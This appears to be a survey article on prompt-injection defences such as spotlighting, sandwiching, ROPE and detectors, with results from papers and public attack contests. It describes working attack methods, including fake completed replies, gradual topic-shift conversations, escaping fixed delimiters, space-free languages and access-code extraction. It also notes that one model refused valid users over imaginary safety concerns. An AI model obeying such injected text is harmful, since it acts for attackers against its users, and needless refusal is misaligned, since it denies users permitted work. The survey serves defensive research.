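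The table gives the attack success rates for GPT-3.5-Turbo, in percent. A dash means that the paper's text gives no figure.

| Defence | Summarising | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 60 | – |
| Written warning | slightly lower | – |
| Warning and delimiters | about 30 | – |
| Datamarking | 3.1 | 8.0 |
| Encoding | 0.0 | 1.8 |

Datamarking also worked on the other models. In summarising, it lowered the attack success rate for text-davinci-003 from 40% to zero. In question answering, the rate with datamarking was zero for text-davinci-003 and 1.0% for GPT-4.

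The sample prompt for datamarking has a longer warning than the one for delimiting, so some of the difference in their results could come from the wording. But a similar warning without any marks hardly helped GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the marks probably account for most of that difference.

Hines and colleagues report in their abstract that spotlighting reduced attack success from more than 50% to below 2%. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, only encoding achieved this, and they advise against using encoding with that model because it has trouble reading encoded text. Some of the attacks may have failed because the model couldn't decode the instructions in them.

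All 1,000 attacks were also variations on one simple idea, an instruction to abandon the task and print a keyword, which is easy to recognise as out of place. No successes in 1,000 attempts suggests that the true success rate for this kind of attack is below about 0.3%, but it is weak evidence about other kinds. An attack that presents its instruction as a necessary step in the user's task, like many of those in *SecPO*'s audit, might be harder for the model to ignore even when every word is marked.

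### What marking does to ordinary tasks

Hines and colleagues tested datamarking on GPT-3.5-Turbo with four benchmarks, covering reading comprehension, yes-or-no questions, word meanings and the sentiment of film reviews. Datamarking did not measurably reduce performance on any of them. Encoding badly damaged GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance, and the model sometimes made mistakes or invented content while decoding. GPT-4 did about as well with encoded text as with plain text on most tasks. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended at least datamarking for all models and encoding for the most capable ones, after testing on the developer's own task.

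Later tests on newer versions of GPT-4 were less favourable. In *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings*, Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) used 50 types of attack hidden in four kinds of material. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Material | GPT-4, no defence | Datamarking | Base64 | GPT-4o, no defence | Datamarking | Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
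| Emails | 14.3 | 7.0 | 3.4 | 12.0 | 9.8 | 1.9 |
| Tables | 34.5 | 10.8 | 10.4 | 36.8 | 13.8 | 1.4 |
| News articles | 25.4 | 23.6 | 8.7 | 26.0 | 22.7 | 5.7 |
| Code | 2.0 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Datamarking stopped more than 60% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in tables, but only about one in ten in news articles. In code, it made GPT-4 more vulnerable. Hines and colleagues had warned that datamarking may not suit some kinds of text, such as code. Its success against the keyword attacks didn't carry over to this wider set. Base64 did much better, but it lowered benchmark scores, as the next table shows.

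| Task | GPT-4, plain text | GPT-4, base64 | GPT-4o, plain text | GPT-4o, base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic questions | 83.0 | 44.6 | 79.9 | 64.9 |
| Mathematics in several languages | 38.6 | 19.1 | 53.1 | 5.2 |
| Translation | 49.2 | 39.9 | 49.6 | 14.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 43.0 | 43.5 | 43.1 | 37.4 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94.2 | 95.9 | 91.7 | 72.8 |

GPT-4 lost nothing on the last two tasks, which resemble those in the 2024 paper, so the two sets of results are compatible. The losses were mainly on tasks where a small decoding error can ruin the answer or where the model has to do more with the text than understand it. GPT-4o, the newer model, lost more than GPT-4 on four of these five tasks, so a developer can't assume that a later model will handle base64 better.

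Zhang and colleagues tried to recover the lost performance by having the model answer three times, once each from the plain text, a base64 version and a version in a simple substitution cipher, and then combining the answers. For GPT-4o, this kept attack success at or below 1.5% and brought the mathematics score back to 52.0. The developer has to pay for at least three model calls instead of one, though the calls can run at the same time.

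### Attackers who know about the marking

Hines and colleagues argue that developers should assume an attacker has read the entire system prompt. If the delimiters are fixed, such an attacker can put the closing symbol in an email and follow it with an instruction, which then appears to be outside the untrusted passage. They therefore advise against using delimiting at all and include it only for comparison.

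Other researchers have often tested delimiting anyway. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, compares its method with fixed delimiters, as in the AgentDojo benchmark. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) also tests delimiting, against one fixed attack on three newer open models. Delimiting lowered the attack's success rate from 26.5% to 23.3% on gpt-oss-120b, from 29.8% to 25.1% on Qwen3-32B and from 22.2% to 13.2% on Llama 3.1 70B. Repeating the user's request lowered the rate further on all three models, to between 11.8% and 16.9%. Poor results for "spotlighting" in such comparisons may therefore be weak evidence about datamarking or encoding.

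Simple datamarking has a different weakness. If the program puts markers only where there are spaces, an instruction written without spaces gets none. Hines and colleagues recommend inserting markers at random positions between tokens instead, which also marks text without spaces. They also suggest using a character reserved for private use, which ordinary text shouldn't contain, and deleting any copies of it from incoming text.

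The program can protect the marker by generating a new one before each call to the model. If it picks k characters at random from a set of N, an attacker has a 1 in Nᵏ chance of guessing the marker. With 20 suitable symbols and a five-character marker, that is 1 in 3.2 million. An attacker who makes m guesses, whether in one email or across many, has a chance of at most m/Nᵏ, so a thousand guesses would give about 1 in 3,200. A sixth character would make each guess 20 times less likely to succeed, but datamarking repeats the marker throughout the document, so a longer one also adds many tokens.

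The calculation assumes the attacker can't see the marker in time to use it. *MetaPI* (2026), which builds prompt injection benchmarks from existing tests of agents, generates one random delimiter per run, so text written before the run could contain it only by luck. But if the agent quoted a marked passage in an outgoing message, an attacker could put the delimiter into a reply that the agent reads later in the same run. Using a new marker for each call removes most of that risk.

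Encoding needs a different precaution. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and applying it twice restores the original. An attacker who knows that a program uses ROT13 can send an instruction already in ROT13, and the program will turn it into plain English. Hines and colleagues prefer base64, which they describe as a one-way transformation that the attacker can't control. That description is a little too strong, because anyone can decode base64, and carefully chosen bytes can produce a readable string of letters when encoded. But most such bytes aren't valid text, so a program that accepts only ordinary text would block most attempts.

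These precautions stop an attacker from forging or escaping the marks, but an instruction can succeed even when it is marked as untrusted. Willison (2023), in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*, showed this with a prompt that asked ChatGPT's underlying model to summarise a delimited text. The text contained a ready-made summary, as if the task were finished, followed by a request for a poem about a panda. The model wrote the poem. The attack contained no delimiters, so random delimiters wouldn't have helped. This was a single demonstration on a 2023 model, and the prompt didn't tell the model to ignore instructions in the text, as spotlighting does. But *The Attacker Moves Second* later found adaptive attacks that worked against spotlighting too.

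*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that marking untrusted text can't guarantee security. The proof covers any marking that preserves the text's content. A model that can use the marked text could, in principle, also recover an instruction from it and obey. Dongol shows that an agent using the worst possible model, which does exactly this, leaks private data however the text is marked. The agent becomes secure only if one assumes that the model respects the marks.

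### The comparison with telephone signalling

Hines and colleagues admit that they don't clearly understand why spotlighting works. They suggest that the transformations may move untrusted text into a different region of the model's internal representations, where the model is less likely to confuse it with instructions. They explain the idea by comparing it with the history of the telephone network.

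In the earliest systems, voices and control signals sometimes interfered with each other. Before moving the signals to a separate channel, engineers gave them high frequencies that ordinary speech didn't reach. This prevented accidental interference but not deliberate imitation.

Hines and colleagues compare spotlighting to keeping control tones and the human voice on separate frequencies. An unmarked prompt lacks this separation because its instructions and data are both ordinary language. Marking should therefore help most with accidental injections, in which a model acts on an instruction meant for a human reader, such as the caterer's request for a reply beginning with "Thursday". Someone who deliberately imitates a trusted instruction is harder to stop.

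The equivalent of a separate channel would be a model that takes instructions only from one input and data from another. Hines and colleagues saw no straightforward way to build one with current designs, but they thought training on prompts with separate fields for instructions and data was a promising approximation.

### How Microsoft uses spotlighting now

Microsoft announced at its 2025 Build conference that it was adding spotlighting to Prompt Shields, its service for detecting attacks on language models. In the preview announcement, Microsoft repeats the fall from over 50% to below 2% and says that developers can use spotlighting to detect suspicious instructions and block unsafe content. Its documentation describes a more limited feature, which converts documents to base64 so that the model treats them as less trustworthy than the user's or developer's text. The model still receives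 any instructions the documents contain.

Spotlighting is still in preview and off by default, according to the documentation. It has no separate charge, but encoded documents use more tokens and may exceed the input limit. Models also occasionally mention the encoding in their replies unprompted. The documentation doesn't list lower accuracy as a limitation. However, Hines and colleagues recommended testing for it, and Zhang and colleagues, some of whom also worked at Microsoft, measured large losses.

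It is also unclear whether agents get this protection. A table in Microsoft's overview of its safety controls marks spotlighting as available for models but not for agents, and says unsupported preview controls have no effect when a developer applies them to an agent. But the guided set-up says it enables spotlighting for agents that call external tools. If the overview is up to date, a developer who follows the guided set-up could be relying on a control that has no effect.

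Microsoft doesn't expect spotlighting to stop every attack. Its 2025 account of its own defences says that spotlighting and carefully written system prompts make injections less likely to succeed, Prompt Shields scans for injections, and access controls and user approval limit the damage. By then, Microsoft described delimiting as using a randomised marker. *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, also from Microsoft, lists spotlighting as one of ten protections and tells developers to design systems assuming that some attacks will succeed. Microsoft's 2026 guidance on protecting the memories that AI systems keep between conversations says that "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary" and recommends enforcing access rules outside the model.

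Dongol proves that one such rule works even with a model that ignores every mark. It applies to agents that fix their plan before reading any outside text. When the agent first reads untrusted material, the surrounding software permanently removes every tool that an injected instruction could call. Under the proof's assumptions, including that each injection triggers only one tool call, an attacker learns nothing from the messages that the planned task couldn't have revealed. But an agent that has to reply to an email after reading it can't do so if the software has removed its ability to send.

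## The 2025 study that attacked twelve published defences

Microsoft tested spotlighting with attacks written in advance and never revised. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such tests can be misleading. They attacked twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

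Three of the twelve defences consist only of text in the prompt: spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and an automatically optimised prompt called RPO. The other nine use further training, separate detector models or checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The researchers left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads outside text, because their attacks would certainly have failed in most of their chosen scenarios.

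### Four kinds of attacker

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, and uses the most promising candidates to propose better ones. The study uses four kinds of attacker, which carry out these steps differently.

A gradient attack requires access to the model's weights. It calculates which token changes would make the harmful reply more likely, then makes those changes. The researchers consider this method unreliable for language models because small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects, and they used it only against RPO.

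In a reinforcement learning attack, one language model learns to write attacks on another. The attacking model had 32 sessions for each case, with five rounds per session. In each round, it tried a text and received the response and its score before trying again. Training adjusted the model's weights in favour of what had worked. The attacking model also received the method section of the paper that introduced the defence.

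The search attack involves no training. It keeps a pool of earlier attempts, from which Gemini 2.5 Pro writes new variants. Gemini receives the target's response to each attempt and a second model's score for it, from 1 to 10. The pool keeps strong attempts of different lengths and styles so that the search doesn't narrow to one idea too early. Each search could make up to 800 queries.

The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, then revise their text. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, and the shortest successful attack in each challenge won $200.

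### Results on AgentDojo

The researchers tested spotlighting and sandwiching on 80 cases from AgentDojo, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. In one case, the user asks who is attending an event, and the injection tries to make the agent send an email to someone else. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The static attack is AgentDojo's standard template, which presents the injection as an important message.

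| Model | No defence, static | No defence, search | Spotlighting, static | Spotlighting, search | Sandwiching, static | Sandwiching, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 100 | 28 | 99 | 21 | 95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35 | 100 | 28 | 99 | 25 | 100 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5 | 96 | 1 | 99 | 4 | 99 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 | 75 | 0 | 47 | 0 | 69 |

*The Attacker Moves Second* summarises these results as success rates "as low as 1%" for static attacks and above 95% for search attacks, for both defences. The 1% comes from Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 with extra training against injections. Even without a prompt defence, the static attack succeeded on this model only 5% of the time. On Gemini and the ordinary Llama, between 21% and 28% of static attacks got past the defences. The low static rates therefore came mostly from the models rather than the defensive text.

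GPT-5 Mini is an exception to the headline figures. The search succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence, 69% with sandwiching and 47% with spotlighting. The researchers conclude that prompt defences offer no improvement over an undefended model, which fits the results for the other three models but not for GPT-5 Mini. They ran the search only once per case, and its results vary a lot between runs, so the gap might shrink with repetition. They predict that more parallel attempts would break GPT-5 Mini too.

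The defences usually had little effect on harmless tasks. Gemini completed 74% of them without a defence, 75% with spotlighting and 73% with sandwiching. Llama's rate, however, fell from 57% to 39% with spotlighting.

In the contest, people found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching. The defences can therefore fail, but these counts don't measure how often. The researchers also report the share of submissions that succeeded with and without each defence, in one scenario per defence. With spotlighting, this share rose from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 10.9% to 2.7% on Grok 4. With sandwiching, it rose from 5.3% to 12.0% on the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 14.3% to 7.8% on Grok 4. On GPT-5 Mini, the share stayed below 1% in both scenarios.

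The increases don't show that the defences made models easier to attack. Anyone who had found a working text had a reason to submit shorter versions of it, which would raise the share of successes.

People and the automated search both attacked 29 scenarios, which included other kinds of defence. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. However, the human result combines the attempts of up to several hundred people, while the search result comes from a single run. The best participant who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75% of them, only slightly more than the search.

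### Why repeating the task often fails

Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that an injected instruction isn't the last one the model reads. This should help most when the injection competes with the request, for example by telling the model to drop its task and write a poem. Many of the successful attacks, like those in *SecPO*'s audit, instead presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to take before it could complete the request.

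Repeating the request doesn't contradict an injection like this. If the model treats the false claim as true, the reminder may give it another reason to take the extra step, which now seems necessary to finish the task. A stronger warning against all such steps would also block legitimate ones, such as asking an event's organiser for the guest list when the calendar entry includes that instruction.

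The problem is probably worse when the user leaves more to the agent. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, sorted the tasks in a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, by how much the user's request specified. With spotlighting, static attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time when the request named the action and every detail, and 45.9% of the time when the agent had to look up a detail. Without a defence, the rates were 37.6% and 60.9%. The two groups may also differ in other ways, but the pattern makes sense, because an agent that must take an address or a price from outside text can't treat everything in that text as irrelevant.

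*The Attacker Moves Second* reports no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the prompt defences in place and those that worked without them. The search tried encodings, foreign languages, computer code and fake system logs, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategy.

### An automatically optimised defensive prompt

Robust prompt optimisation (RPO), a defence designed for jailbreaks, tests whether better wording makes defensive text more effective. Its developers gather earlier attacks, generate more with automated tools, and use a gradient method to search for a prompt that prevents harmful replies to them.

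The reinforcement learning attack succeeded against RPO 98% of the time on requests from HarmBench, and the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* prints one successful attack as an example, which presents the request as research for a spy novel, a familiar kind of jailbreak. Optimising the prompt against known attacks evidently didn't make the model resist even this one.

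RPO's developers could optimise the prompt only against existing attacks, while the attackers could optimise against the finished prompt. The rates show that RPO can fail almost completely, but without matching rates for the same model undefended, they don't show whether RPO made attacks any harder.

### Delimiters, datamarking and a more gradual attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* describes spotlighting as delimiter tokens around trusted text, although Hines and colleagues designed it to mark untrusted text. AgentDojo's version uses fixed delimiters, the variant Hines and colleagues advise against, so the 99% attack success rates don't directly measure how well datamarking or encoding would do.

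They are still a bad sign for datamarking. The successful attacks on spotlighting that the paper prints, like Willison's request for a panda poem, contain no delimiters and worked from inside the marked passage. They read like notices about a step the agent must take. To stop them, the marks on every word would have to make the model more suspicious of a plausible notice.

*TopicAttack* (2025) is a harder test than the static attacks, though it doesn't revise its text against each defence. Most injections change the subject abruptly. This attack uses a model such as GPT-4o to write a fake five-exchange conversation between a user and an assistant that moves gradually from the subject of the surrounding document to the attacker's instruction. The injected text opens with a fake reply suggesting that the assistant has already finished the user's task. It ends with an instruction to treat whatever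 follows as data, which is meant to counter sandwiching. The attacker doesn't need to know the user's request, the system prompt or the defence.

The table compares it with two simpler attacks on 900 questions each from SQuAD and TriviaQA. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Attack | SQuAD, no defence | SQuAD, sandwiching | SQuAD, spotlighting | TriviaQA, no defence | TriviaQA, sandwiching | TriviaQA, spotlighting |
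|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 62.9 | 26.0 | 41.6 | 23.5 | 12.6 | 5.6 |
| Fake completed reply | 89.1 | 36.5 | 89.6 | 88.7 | 34.5 | 84.6 |
| TopicAttack | 94.5 | 76.0 | 91.8 | 96.2 | 74.1 | 93.6 |

On TriviaQA, spotlighting stopped about three quarters of the plain-instruction attacks that otherwise succeeded, but almost none of those that used fake completed replies, the trick Willison had demonstrated in 2023. Sandwiching stopped about 60% of the fake-reply attacks, perhaps because repeating the request contradicts the claim that the task is finished. Against TopicAttack, sandwiching stopped only about a fifth.

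These are small models, but *TopicAttack* also covers larger ones, commercial models such as GPT-4.1, and agents. It reports success rates above 90% in most cases across all of these, even with defences. It also measures the ratio of the models' attention on the injected instruction to their attention on the original one. Attacks were more likely to succeed when this ratio was higher, and TopicAttack raised it much more than the simpler attacks did. This fits what Geng and colleagues found about attention.

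*TopicAttack* describes spotlighting as special tokens that mark the data, which could mean either delimiters or datamarking. If the researchers used datamarking, the results show that it fails against a smooth change of subject, at least in small models. The results don't measure encoding, but there is reason to doubt that it would be safe, because a model that decodes the text still ends up with the same fake conversation.

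### How much it costs to find an attack

The main limit of *The Attacker Moves Second* is that its attackers had large resources. The researchers tested whether each defence could be broken, and say they did not aim to measure how hard that was. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of GPUs can overcome it in a day. That is a reasonable standard for a claim of robustness, but a developer who can detect and block repeated attempts also needs to know whether an attack takes ten attempts or ten thousand.

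The study gives some evidence on this for AgentDojo. The table shows the median number of queries before the search found its first successful text.

| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 58 | 73.5 | 38 |

For the first three models, the prompt defences barely increased the attacker's work. Switching from the ordinary Llama to Meta SecAlign more than doubled the number of queries, so the extra training helped more than either defence, although it didn't prevent the attacks.

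The medians leave out failed searches. For GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting, the search succeeded in only 47% of cases, so more than half the time it had found no working text after 800 queries. The median of 73.5 therefore greatly understates the effort needed.

The search also had access to the target's response to each attempt. Someone who emails a stranger's agent usually can't see its responses, and would need a similar system to practise on.

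Finding a short adversarial input can take many queries. According to a note in the paper, GCG, an older gradient method, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to optimise a suffix of only 20 tokens. That is 256,000 queries, or 12,800 for each token of the suffix. If each query were 1,000 tokens long, the search would process 256 million tokens, compared with 14,000 tokens for 14 queries.

The methods pursue different goals, and GCG needs access to a model's weights, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But it shows that an attack's length is a poor guide to how much work it takes to produce. GCG produces a very short string after an enormous search. The search attack writes readable sentences and often needs only a few dozen queries. TopicAttack uses a longer text but needs no queries to the target, because another model writes the conversation in advance. If a developer limited the length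 of untrusted text, a 20-token suffix would still fit, but TopicAttack might not.

### A comparison of prompt defences in 2026

Ma and colleagues compared their own defence, ROPE, with eleven others, including sandwiching and spotlighting. They used AgentDojo's standard static attack and AutoDojo, an automated attack that targets the defended agent and rewrites each injection over six rounds. The table gives average success rates on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks, in percent.

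| Agent model | No defence, static | Sandwiching, static | Sandwiching, adaptive | Spotlighting, static | Spotlighting, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59.6 | 44.3 | 36.9 | 52.6 | 46.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.5 | 48.6 | 30.2 | 52.9 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3 | 84.0 | 68.4 | 86.5 | 68.8 |

The adaptive attack did worse than the static one in every comparison, including against GPT-4o mini without a defence, where it succeeded 52.5% of the time. Six rounds of rewriting apparently produced weaker text than the standard template, so the lower rates don't show that the defences resist adaptation. Since a real attacker could use whichever attack worked better, the higher rate in each pair is the better guide to the risk. The 800-query search is more informative about these defences because this adaptive attack was a weak test.

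Prompt defences looked somewhat better on AgentDyn, where tasks often require an agent to change its plans as it learns more. Averaged over four models, the static attack succeeded 50% of the time without a defence, 38% with spotlighting and 34% with sandwiching. Sandwiching helped Gemini 2.5 Flash the most, lowering the attack's success rate from 50.8% to 18.2%. But it also lowered the share of harmless tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 36.7% to 16.7%. Spotlighting had a similar effect on both rates. Some of the apparent protection may therefore have come from the agent becoming less capable overall.

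In ROPE, a model uses the user's request to set rules before the agent reads any outside text. The rules specify which sources may supply sensitive values, such as the recipient of a payment. An ordinary program then checks each action against them, so the defence doesn't depend on the agent recognising an attack. If the user asks the agent to answer Alice, for example, the address has to come from the request or from a source the user named. Rewording an injection can change what the agent tries to do, but Ma and colleagues prove that it can't change whether the program accepts a given value. This removes much of the benefit of searching for better wording, provided the system identifies its sources correctly.

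On AgentDyn, static attacks succeeded against ROPE at most 0.3% of the time, and AutoDojo did no better. The agents completed 59% to 84% as many harmless tasks as they did without a defence. On AgentDojo, where more of the attacks targeted things that ROPE doesn't check, static attacks succeeded 3.7% to 4.6% of the time and adaptive attacks 2.8% to 5.0%.

Most of the attacks that still succeeded did so through text that the agent wrote. In one test, the user asked the agent to send a colleague a summary of an article, and the article contained an instruction to send the colleague a link. ROPE allowed the message because the user had named the recipient, and it had no rule about the message's content.

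## Public contests between defensive prompts and short attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* recruited human attackers through an online contest but chose the defences itself. In an earlier online game, players wrote both the defences and the attacks.

### A game with equal budgets

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes a game that simulates a bank. Each player protects an account with an opening text, a secret access code and a closing text. Another player, who can see none of these, submits an attack. The game puts the attack between the opening and closing texts and sends the whole prompt to GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the model replies "access granted", the attacker takes part of the account's money. Otherwise, the defender earns a small reward. The game saves a defence only if the correct code works, so players can't just tell the model to refuse everyone.

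The defender's opening text could have up to 300 tokens and the closing text up to 200, which together equal the attacker's limit of 500. The closing text came after the attack, as in prompt sandwiching. Players submitted 126,808 attacks (69,906 distinct) and 46,457 defences (39,731 distinct).

Toyer and colleagues narrowed the defences to 3,839 that weren't near-copies of others, had short access codes and accepted the right code on at least two of three models. In a sample of the successful ones, most were plain instructions to accept one code and reject everything else. Players often gave the model a role, warned it about untrusted input, added delimiters, repeated their instructions or gave examples. The sample doesn't show which of these features made a defence last.

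Regularly revising a defence probably mattered more than any particular wording. Players could read every attack on their own account, so a player beaten by a new trick could patch their defence and then use the trick on someone else. Toyer and colleagues report that successful strategies spread in this way until most active accounts could resist them. Over nine weeks, attackers moved from direct requests to a role-play, and then to a rare token that GPT-3.5 Turbo handled badly.

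Some defences also exposed the secret they protected, because players often wrote the access code into their opening or closing text. An attacker could get the model to reveal its instructions and then enter the code. Toyer and colleagues identified 2,326 likely attacks of this kind, compared with 1,586 that seemed to win access without the code.

They also built a test from 775 pairs of attacks and defences, keeping only pairs where the attack had fooled at least two of three reference models. The table shows some other models' results in percent.

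| Model | Attacks resisted | Correct codes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.3 | 81.7 |
| Claude 2.0 | 53.1 | 52.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1 | 45.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 66.1 | 19.1 |

Llama 2 7B resisted more attacks than the 70B version, but it also denied access to four in five users who entered the right code. It often refused to follow any instructions, citing imaginary safety concerns.

### An email assistant with published defences

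In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) set a task closer to real use. Entrants wrote an email to a simulated user whose assistant could send messages. The user asked the assistant only for a summary or an answer to a question, but the email had to make it send a particular message to a particular address. Entrants never saw the assistant's replies, but they learned which steps of each attack had worked. They knew which defences they faced, but not the system prompt, the exact markers or the full name of the email tool.

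At level 1, the assistant read two emails, with the attack second. At level 2, it read ten, with the attack in the middle. At level 3, it searched for the ten emails most relevant to a question, so the attack also had to appear in the search results. Level 4 worked the same way, but the attacker had to steal a profit forecast from another email.

Each level came with two models, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and five defences. The first was spotlighting, with random delimiters and datamarking. The second was the classifier behind Microsoft's Prompt Shields. The third was an LLM judge, a language model instructed to flag injections. The fourth, TaskTracker, used a model's activations to check whether outside text had changed the model's task. The fifth combined the other four.

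The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions from 292 teams with 621 registered participants. About 3,000 submissions, less than 1%, succeeded. Detectors flagged another 21,400 that would otherwise have worked.

The assistant called the email tool in response to 19% of the submissions that a detector flagged, but only 4% of the unflagged ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues see this as a trade-off, in which wording that evades a detector is less likely to influence the assistant. Some of the gap may have another cause, because the unflagged group includes every submission to the spotlighting levels, which had no detector.

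The next table gives two measures of difficulty. The success rates are for level 4 with GPT-4o-mini and count each team once. Abdelnabi and colleagues calculated the average number of failed submissions for the three detectors across all levels, including only teams that eventually succeeded.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Failed submissions before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields classifier | 60.0% | 89 |
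| Spotlighting | 52.9% | – |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 506 |
| All four | 16.6% | – |

More than half the teams that tried beat spotlighting, the only one of the four defences that works by changing the prompt. Every level had some defence, so these rates don't show how many more teams would have succeeded without any. Teams varied widely around the averages in the last column, with a standard deviation of almost 950 for the LLM judge.

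One winning team got past spotlighting by translating its instructions into languages written without spaces, such as Japanese. Hines and colleagues had warned about this weakness. Another team inserted misleading summaries, which worked better on GPT-4o-mini than on Phi-3.

A second phase in March and April 2025 brought in another 218 participants and 90,916 submissions. Nobody beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. By then the organisers had added defensive instructions and delimiters to every level, updated the detectors and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. They made these changes together, so they can't say how much the extra defensive text contributed.

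The strongest protection also wrongly flagged some ordinary email. Of 1,000 real workplace messages from the energy company Enron, the LLM judge wrongly flagged 5%, and the detectors together flagged 10%.

Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the attacks unchanged on models outside the contest, where they succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini, 32% on Meta SecAlign and 23% on GPT-5 with high reasoning. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on patterns in the successful ones. Without feedback from the targets, 18% of these worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2.

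### Why Phi-3 seemed almost unbeatable

On the three levels with ten emails, almost no submission succeeded against Phi-3 with spotlighting. The text-based defence may explain this result, but Phi-3 may also have been unable to process the instructions in the submissions.

In the published prompt, an eight-character string replaces each space. The string is longer than most English words, and a model would probably read it as several tokens. Ten emails marked this way would be several times their normal length, and most of the text would be meaningless. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that Phi-3 couldn't process the formatting properly.

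Phi-3 was also unreliable at using tools because its developers hadn't trained it to call them. It sometimes wrote a call in the wrong format, which counted as a failed attack in the contest. The markers could therefore have lowered the success rate by causing more formatting errors, even if Phi-3 never treated an instruction as untrusted.

The results at level 1, where the model had only two emails to read, fit this explanation. Spotlighting seemed to protect GPT-4o-mini better than Phi-3 at that level. If the marks had led Phi-3 to treat the emails as untrusted, it should have resisted the attacks well there too.

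Protecting Phi-3 is useless if the model can no longer write useful summaries, which a developer could check by giving it the marked emails without an attack and reading its output. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider the GPT-4o-mini results more realistic because that model remained useful with spotlighting.

Surprisingly, teams succeeded against GPT-4o-mini least often at level 1, where the context was shortest and the attack came last. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that longer contexts may make the model easier to attack. However, the position of the attack also changed between levels, and teams often worked out a strategy on one level before using it on others.

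### How long the winning emails were

Submissions to LLMail-Inject ranged from a few tokens to several hundred. One successful email of about 80 words reads like a note from a stressed friend and offers pizza and beer in return for a favour. The assistant's system prompt contained at least six sentences against acting on such requests.

Winning teams' accounts suggest that the best length depended on the defence. To get past the LLM judge, one team joined several invented email conversations, because a long, coherent thread was less likely to look suspicious. Another team found that more context helped up to a point and then made attacks less effective. In the second phase, one team could trigger the Phi model by adding a single sentence to the end of an email, but needed more elaborate text for GPT-4o-mini. Another team found that complex attacks evaded detection better but worked less often.

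These are the winners' own impressions, but they fit the gap in tool calls between flagged and unflagged submissions. An attacker may need very little text to steer the assistant but much more to make that text look innocent to a separate judge.

### The 2026 competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that compared models rather than defences. Gray Swan ran the contest over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. It asked providers to switch off any filters around their models, so the results measure how well the models themselves resist injections.

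The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use ordinary tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In most of them, the attack had to cause a harmful action and keep the agent from revealing it in its final reply. Participants saw the conversation leading up to their text and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers rarely know this much, but participants had only one turn to succeed.

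Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37. More capable models weren't reliably more resistant. Gemini and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of difficult science questions, but the success rate was 4.8% against Kimi, compared with Gemini's 8.5%. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more to its resistance than its general ability does.

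They then selected 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker who practises only on a weak open model may therefore learn little about attacking a strong one.

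Only 44 of the replayed attacks came from Opus 4.5, and participants could refine an idea on one model before trying it on another. Some of those attacks may have worked widely because their writers had already refined them on other models. One group of near-identical attacks, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

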